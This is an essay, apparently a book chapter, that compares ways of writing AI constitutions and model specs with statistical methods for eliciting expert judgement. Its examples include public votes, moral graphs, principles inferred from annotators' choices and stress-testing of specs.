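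Specialists' time is the main cost. At $300 an hour, five experts in an eight-hour workshop cost $12,000. O'Hagan's workshop produced three distributions, so each would cost $4,000 before paying the facilitator. Jiang and colleagues find that 15 minutes is generally enough to discuss two quantities. At that pace, three specialists would spend a combined 22.5 minutes on each response, which would cost $112.50. Discussing all 360 responses would cost $40,500, compared with $10,800 for having all three specialists rate each response once, at two minutes per rating. Discussing only the most disputed tenth would cost about $4,050. The best time to discuss definitions is near the start, because a definition settled on the tenth response applies to the remaining 350.

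## Writing a constitution as an elicitation exercise

Specialists who discuss a single chatbot reply can all read the same text, but a principle such as "be honest" covers millions of replies, and someone who endorses it may not have any of them in mind. Statisticians have a similar problem with parameters, the numbers inside a model that nobody observes.

### Asking about outcomes

In 1980 Joseph Kadane and colleagues argued that facilitators should ask experts about things they can observe and work back to the parameters. Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, turned this advice into a procedure for many kinds of model:

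1. The modeller chooses a model of the data and a family of priors for its parameters.
2. The facilitator divides the possible outcomes into categories, and the expert gives a probability for each.
3. Software calculates the probabilities that a given prior implies for the same categories, by averaging the model's predictions over all the parameter values that the prior allows.
4. The software looks for the prior whose implied probabilities best match the expert's, allowing for some imprecision in her answers.
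5. It reports how good the match is. A poor match may mean that the model itself can't express what she believes.

The expert never has to think about a parameter, although dividing outcomes into categories does invite the range-frequency compromise.

Working back from outcomes doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose the paediatrician expects a child to take 20 days to recover, with a standard deviation of 10 days. Some of that spread comes from differences between children (σ) and some from her own uncertainty about the average (τ). Her answer settles only the total:

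σ² + τ² = 100.

A σ of 8 and a τ of 6 fit perfectly, but so do a σ of 6 and a τ of 8. To distinguish between them, the facilitator could ask about the average recovery time of 100 children. The standard deviation of that average would be 6.1 days for the first pair and 8.0 days for the second.

### Principles and cases

The principles in a constitution resemble parameters, and concrete cases resemble outcomes. Most people can say whether a reply to a grieving widow is too blunt, but few can say how much weight honesty should carry against kindness. A developer could therefore collect verdicts on cases and look for principles that would produce them. The paediatrician's problem would come up here too. If the frank reply was also the kind one in every case, the developer couldn't tell from the verdicts which principle people cared about.

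Judges face this problem, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. They look for the pattern in earlier decisions, but when several rules fit the precedents equally well, they have to choose among them on other grounds, such as justice or policy.

Principles differ from parameters in two ways. A formula connects a parameter to its outcomes, so everyone who uses the same prior gets the same predictions, whereas two language models may interpret the same principle differently and give different replies. A principle can also give someone a reason to change their judgment about a case, whereas a statistician whose prior makes absurd predictions changes the prior. Suppose a mother believes in privacy but thinks a chatbot should help her read her teenage son's diary. When she notices the conflict, she may well keep the principle and change her mind about the diary. A developer should therefore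 ask people about both principles and cases, show them where their answers conflict, and let them revise either.

### Splitting a hard question

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* recommends another way to make questions easier, called elaboration. The facilitator replaces a hard question with several easier ones that are independent, meaning that learning the answer to one wouldn't change the expert's beliefs about the others. O'Hagan's example of two independent quantities is the date of Britain's next general election and the date of the next lunar eclipse visible from his home. The Horizon 2035 team used elaboration when it asked its experts only about the change in the rate of health conditions.

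Some disputes about values can be split much as the psychiatrists' dispute about cold replies was, with experts estimating the risk and the public deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose people disagree about whether a chatbot should give calorie counts to anyone who asks, because some users have eating disorders. If experts estimate that one user in 500 would be harmed, and the public wants the chatbot to refuse only if at least one in 100 would be, the chatbot should give the counts. If a new study changed the estimate, the developer could apply the same threshold without another vote. The developer should ask the public for its threshold before revealing the estimate, or people may pick whichever threshold gives the result they already wanted.

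Conflicting principles are harder to split because they are not independent. How much honesty people want depends on how much unkindness it would involve. Nearly everyone may endorse "be honest" and "be kind" when asked about each separately, but those two votes don't show what to do when the principles clash. Elaboration would make the clash a separate question about a particular kind of situation, such as how frank to be with someone who has just received a diagnosis.

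Developers writing a long constitution also need a way to decide which questions deserve people's time. For studies with many unknown quantities, O'Hagan describes a shortcut recommended by the European Food Safety Authority. The team makes a rough estimate of each quantity, varies the estimates one at a time, and carefully elicits only the quantities that change the result. A developer could likewise remove one principle at a time from a draft and see whether the system's replies change. If they don't, there is little reason to have a citizens' panel discuss that principle.

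### The public sets the aims and experts write the rules

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) separated facts from values in much this way for chatbot replies about mental health. For each type of query (informational, non-urgent and high-risk), members of the American public chose the objectives and seven mental health experts wrote rules for achieving them.

About 300 people took part in an online dialogue, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that had support across social groups. Experts spent two hours refining the drafts. About 300 people then voted on the results, and an objective was kept if it had more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in the least supportive group. The final sets had 96 to 98 per cent support overall and at least 92 per cent in every group.

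An earlier project had asked the public to approve a whole mental health policy and got 76 per cent approval. Konya and colleagues suspect that people who disagree about consequences can still agree about aims. That is plausible, but people also agree easily on aims when they don't have to give anything up for them.

The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of query. They then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective, and the researchers scored it as

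(share of experts who said it would help) − (share who said it would hurt).

The scores averaged 0.35 and became the rules' weights. If a reply fully follows a rule weighted 0.6 (+1) but breaks one weighted 0.2 (−1), its overall score is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.5. GPT-4o judged how well each reply followed the rules. On 65 replies, the overall scores correlated closely (0.84) with experts' own ratings of how well the replies served the objectives.

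The rules therefore seem to capture expert judgement well. But the public never rated the replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who endorsed the objectives would like the resulting chatbot. The weighted average also assumes that the rules don't interact, which Konya and colleagues list as a limitation.

### A thousand Americans vote on principles

In the best-known public exercise, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 American adults in 2023 and asked them about principles directly (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The invitation was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional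 AI public input process*, 2023).

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, or on all of them if there were fewer. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers multiplied the two rates of agreement:

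group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

This pooling rule protects minorities better than a simple majority does. A statement scores 0.72 if 85 per cent of each group agrees with it, but only 0.59 if 98 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agree. If the groups were the same size, 79 per cent of all voters would support the second statement.

The lowest score accepted was 0.723. The researchers had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They wanted the two documents to be similar enough that the same training would work for both. But this meant that how much agreement a public principle needed depended on the length of Anthropic's text.

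The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

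These differences fit the documents, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They also acknowledge that people voted on each principle separately, so the model had to settle any conflicts by itself. The votes did not cover trade-offs between principles, which a constitution most needs to settle.

### Seeds and moderators

Polis needs statements for the first visitors to vote on. The researchers wrote 21 of these seed statements, seven based on Anthropic's constitution. They tried to include a range of views, for example that AI should prioritise marginalised communities and that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed things that a constitution couldn't cover.

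Seeds are also anchors. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the early voters were likely to see mostly seeds. That argument applies better to the votes than to the statements people wrote. Early participants may have copied the seeds' subjects and style, and later participants may have copied the early ones. To measure the effect, the researchers could have given different seeds to randomly chosen groups and compared what each group wrote.

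Moderators had more obvious influence, since they removed about three-quarters of the submitted statements. Most of their grounds were uncontroversial, such as duplication, nonsense and hatred, but "irrelevant" was less clear-cut. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent with an email account can report illegal activity, and whether it should is now a serious question of values. A moderator who removes a statement as impractical should keep it on a public list, so that somebody can bring it back when the technology changes.

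In the mental health project, GPT-4 and the experts both reworked the public's ideas before the final vote. That vote shows that people accepted the edited objectives, but not whether they would have preferred something the editors left out.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises public votes on principles for favouring vague statements, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." Its own method, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with a case:

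1. Each participant picks one of three requests to a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one from someone curious about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.
2. GPT-4 interviews her about what the chatbot should consider. If she answers with a slogan, it asks about choices she has made in her own life and what she paid attention to.
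3. GPT-4 turns her answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which she can edit.
4. She reads three stories, also by GPT-4, in which somebody moves from one participant's value to another's. She says whether the person became wiser.
5. If most people who judged a move say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. They then rank the values with PageRank, a formula first used for web pages. A value ranks highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from values that rank highly themselves.

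The study's 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically finished in 15 minutes. Their answers produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop among the arrows. Afterwards, 89 per cent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

Each arrow applies to a particular context, such as "when advising someone in distress", so which of two values takes priority can depend on the situation. Specifying the context partly serves as elaboration. When values still conflict, the method looks for a third that balances them. If it finds none, it leaves the conflict out of the graph and makes no recommendation, which happened about 4 per cent of the time.

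The stories are the weakest part of the evidence. GPT-4 writes them to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so people may be approving a persuasive story. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* acknowledges this risk. The researchers could test for it by generating a story for each direction of the change and showing each version to half the participants. If a majority approved both versions, the arrow between the two values would reflect the writing rather than a judgment about which value is wiser.

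Participants were about as likely to choose values written for other requests (38.3 per cent of the time) as values written for their own (38.2 per cent). The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that most of the cards sound agreeable whatever the request.

### Working back from choices

Developers already have millions of verdicts on cases, in the form of annotators' choices between responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to look for principles that would explain those choices:

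1. The model reads each pair of responses, sees which one the annotator chose, and proposes principles that might explain why.
2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one from each group at random.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, to see how many choices it predicts correctly.
5. The software keeps the principles that predict best, up to a fixed number.

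The researchers then give the finished list to a language model and measure how often it makes the same choices as the annotators, which corresponds to the last step in Hartmann's procedure. In a demanding test, they reversed the labels in a dataset, so that the "preferred" response was the one people had rejected. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27 per cent of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 of these choices, it agreed with 66 per cent of 65 others. A short list of principles can therefore capture information about a set of choices, though this one left a third of the new choices unexplained.

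Findeis and colleagues emphasise that a rule can predict choices without explaining them. Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate response, and it happens to be the longer one in 90 of 100 pairs. "Choose the longer response" will then predict 90 per cent of their choices, although none of them cared about length. To find out which rule the annotators followed, the developer needs pairs in which the short response is accurate and the long one isn't, rather than more pairs of the same kind.

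Small samples add another risk, because a rule can match a few choices by chance. Findeis and colleagues derived personal constitutions for two users from only 9 and 12 choices, with none held back for testing. If software tried 100 unrelated rules, each no better than a coin toss, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one matched eight or more of nine choices. A personal constitution based on so few choices is best treated as a list of guesses to show the user.

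### Adding people's reasons

Asking annotators for their reasons should narrow the possible explanations for their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer one, writing that the shorter one seemed "a little snarky" and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. Without that reason, a model might learn from the choice that people want more detail.

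Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, builds half its principles from such reasons and half from PRISM, where people had described in their own words how AI should behave. GPT-4.1 rewrites these texts as principles, software groups similar ones, and GPT-4.1 summarises each group. The software then picks the reason-based summaries that best predict annotators' choices and the PRISM-based summaries whose underlying statements are most alike.

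Bell and colleagues showed 51 people a ten-point constitution made in this way and one made by the inverse method. 41 people preferred the new constitution for their own use, and 10 preferred the inverse one. The split was almost the same when they chose for the whole country. People who preferred the new constitution often mentioned accuracy, safety or fairness, while the inverse constitution was mostly about clear and detailed answers.

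It isn't clear that the reasons made the difference. The inverse method used only the annotators' choices, and annotators comparing everyday replies rarely need to think about safety. Fairness came up in 0.7 per cent of their written reasons, compared with 11.5 per cent of the PRISM statements. The new constitution might have won because of the PRISM half alone. Comparing constitutions built from choices, from reasons and from general statements would show how much each contributes. Stated reasons also aren't always the real ones, as when Wu's participants defended responses they had rejected.

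The result does show a weakness in inferring principles from cases. If a model already refuses to insult people, annotators will rarely see an insult, and their choices won't reveal a principle against insults. Asking people directly what they care about helps fill such gaps.

When another 50 people rated principles from the two constitutions one at a time, the new constitution's advantage disappeared, and the inverse principles scored slightly higher for fairness. People apparently judge a constitution by what it covers as a whole, which a vote on separate statements can't capture. Bell and colleagues consider their output a draft that the people affected should discuss and ratify, because no participant had approved the final wording before the software selected it.

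OpenAI has used people's judgments of specific cases to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible responses to contentious requests, then compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Spec. The rankings broadly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and rejected or postponed other changes. This resembles Hartmann's procedure, since people judged outcomes and the company adjusted the principles. But OpenAI decided which disagreements justified a change, whereas a statistician would fit all the answers with a formula.

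### The companies' own documents

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other organisations' rules. In January 2026 the company published a much longer one, which explains its reasoning in prose and relies more on judgement than on rules. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. The table compares these documents with the record of a SHELF workshop.

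| | SHELF record | Anthropic's 2026 constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Names, expertise and conflicts of interest | Names the main authors and describes what they did | Published in the company's name |
| Definitions | All the experts agree on the quantity's exact definition | Defines roles such as "operator"; ethical words keep their ordinary meaning | Defines technical terms and whose instructions take priority |
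| Evidence | A dossier that everyone reviews | Gives reasons but no dossier | Gives reasons; a separate report covers the public survey |
| Dissent | Private judgements and a summary of the arguments | Discusses open problems, but not who disagreed about what | The survey report lists public suggestions not adopted; no record of internal dissent |
| Cases | Experts test their judgements against imagined results | Some examples in the text | Many sample requests with good and bad responses |

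Both companies explain themselves well. They give reasons for many of their choices, and OpenAI's sample responses show readers what a principle means in practice. Anthropic's decision to leave words like "good" undefined would be a fault in a SHELF workshop, where two experts with different definitions would be estimating different things. It is more defensible in a constitution that must cover situations nobody has foreseen, but it leaves more of the interpretation to the model.

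Neither company has published a full account of the drafts it rejected, the evidence it considered or the objections its own staff raised, so outsiders can't tell whether a given passage was obvious to everyone or was adopted after a close argument. A company worried about exposing its employees could follow SHELF, whose record names the participants and reports the arguments but doesn't say who made which argument.

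Anthropic asked Claude models for comments on its constitution, but acknowledges that Claude's agreement is weak evidence that the text is right, because training on the document shapes that agreement. A facilitator would have the same doubt about an expert who approved a probability curve after being taught to like it.

### Looking for contradictions

People who read a list of principles can easily miss a conflict between them. The constitution that Bell's participants preferred includes one principle favouring natural expression over "rigid structural constraints" and another calling for detailed, step-by-step instructions. These conflict when somebody wants help with a recipe. Yet 25 participants rated that constitution the more coherent of the two constitutions, and 9 chose the other.

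Testing a constitution on cases works better than rereading it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a model to favour one legitimate value over another. They gave these to twelve leading models and found that the models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. They reasoned that clear guidance should produce similar answers, so divergence may reveal a contradiction or a gap in the guidance.

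They checked this against OpenAI's Model Spec, using five OpenAI models. Requests that caused high disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to make all five models break the Spec frequently. The three AI judges that assessed compliance often disagreed with one another, which suggests that some passages allow more than one reading. Divergence is an easy way to find the passages that people should examine, but it doesn't prove that the text is bad, since models from different companies have different training and follow different documents.

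The method would also suit the public exercises. Before anyone ratifies a constitution, the developer could generate cases where its principles conflict and have participants judge a sample of them. Their verdicts would supply the missing information about trade-offs. If people agreed on the principles but split evenly on the cases, the developer would know that the consensus was only about wording.

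### Authorship and responsibility

A company that writes its own constitution is making a commitment about how its product will behave. The constitution need not be an attempt to measure what people value, although the discussion above treats it as one. We expect whoever writes a doctor's code of ethics or a newspaper's editorial policy to give reasons and take responsibility for the consequences, not to match average public opinion. An author can also settle trade-offs and keep the document coherent, which has proved hard in the public exercises.

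Public input can even weaken responsibility, because a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice could use the excuse that a thousand people voted for the principle involved. The company still chose the sample, wrote the seed statements, set the cut-off and trained the model, and it should answer for those decisions whether or not it held a vote.

This is a good reason not to judge every constitution by how well it matches a survey, but it doesn't excuse an author from finding out how other people read the text or what happens when its principles conflict. Judges don't measure public opinion either, but they usually publish their reasons, and on many courts dissenting judges publish theirs too. Authorship is also a weaker defence when a company says its constitution reflects the public's values. That is a factual claim, and readers are entitled to ask who answered, what the question was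 and how many people said no.
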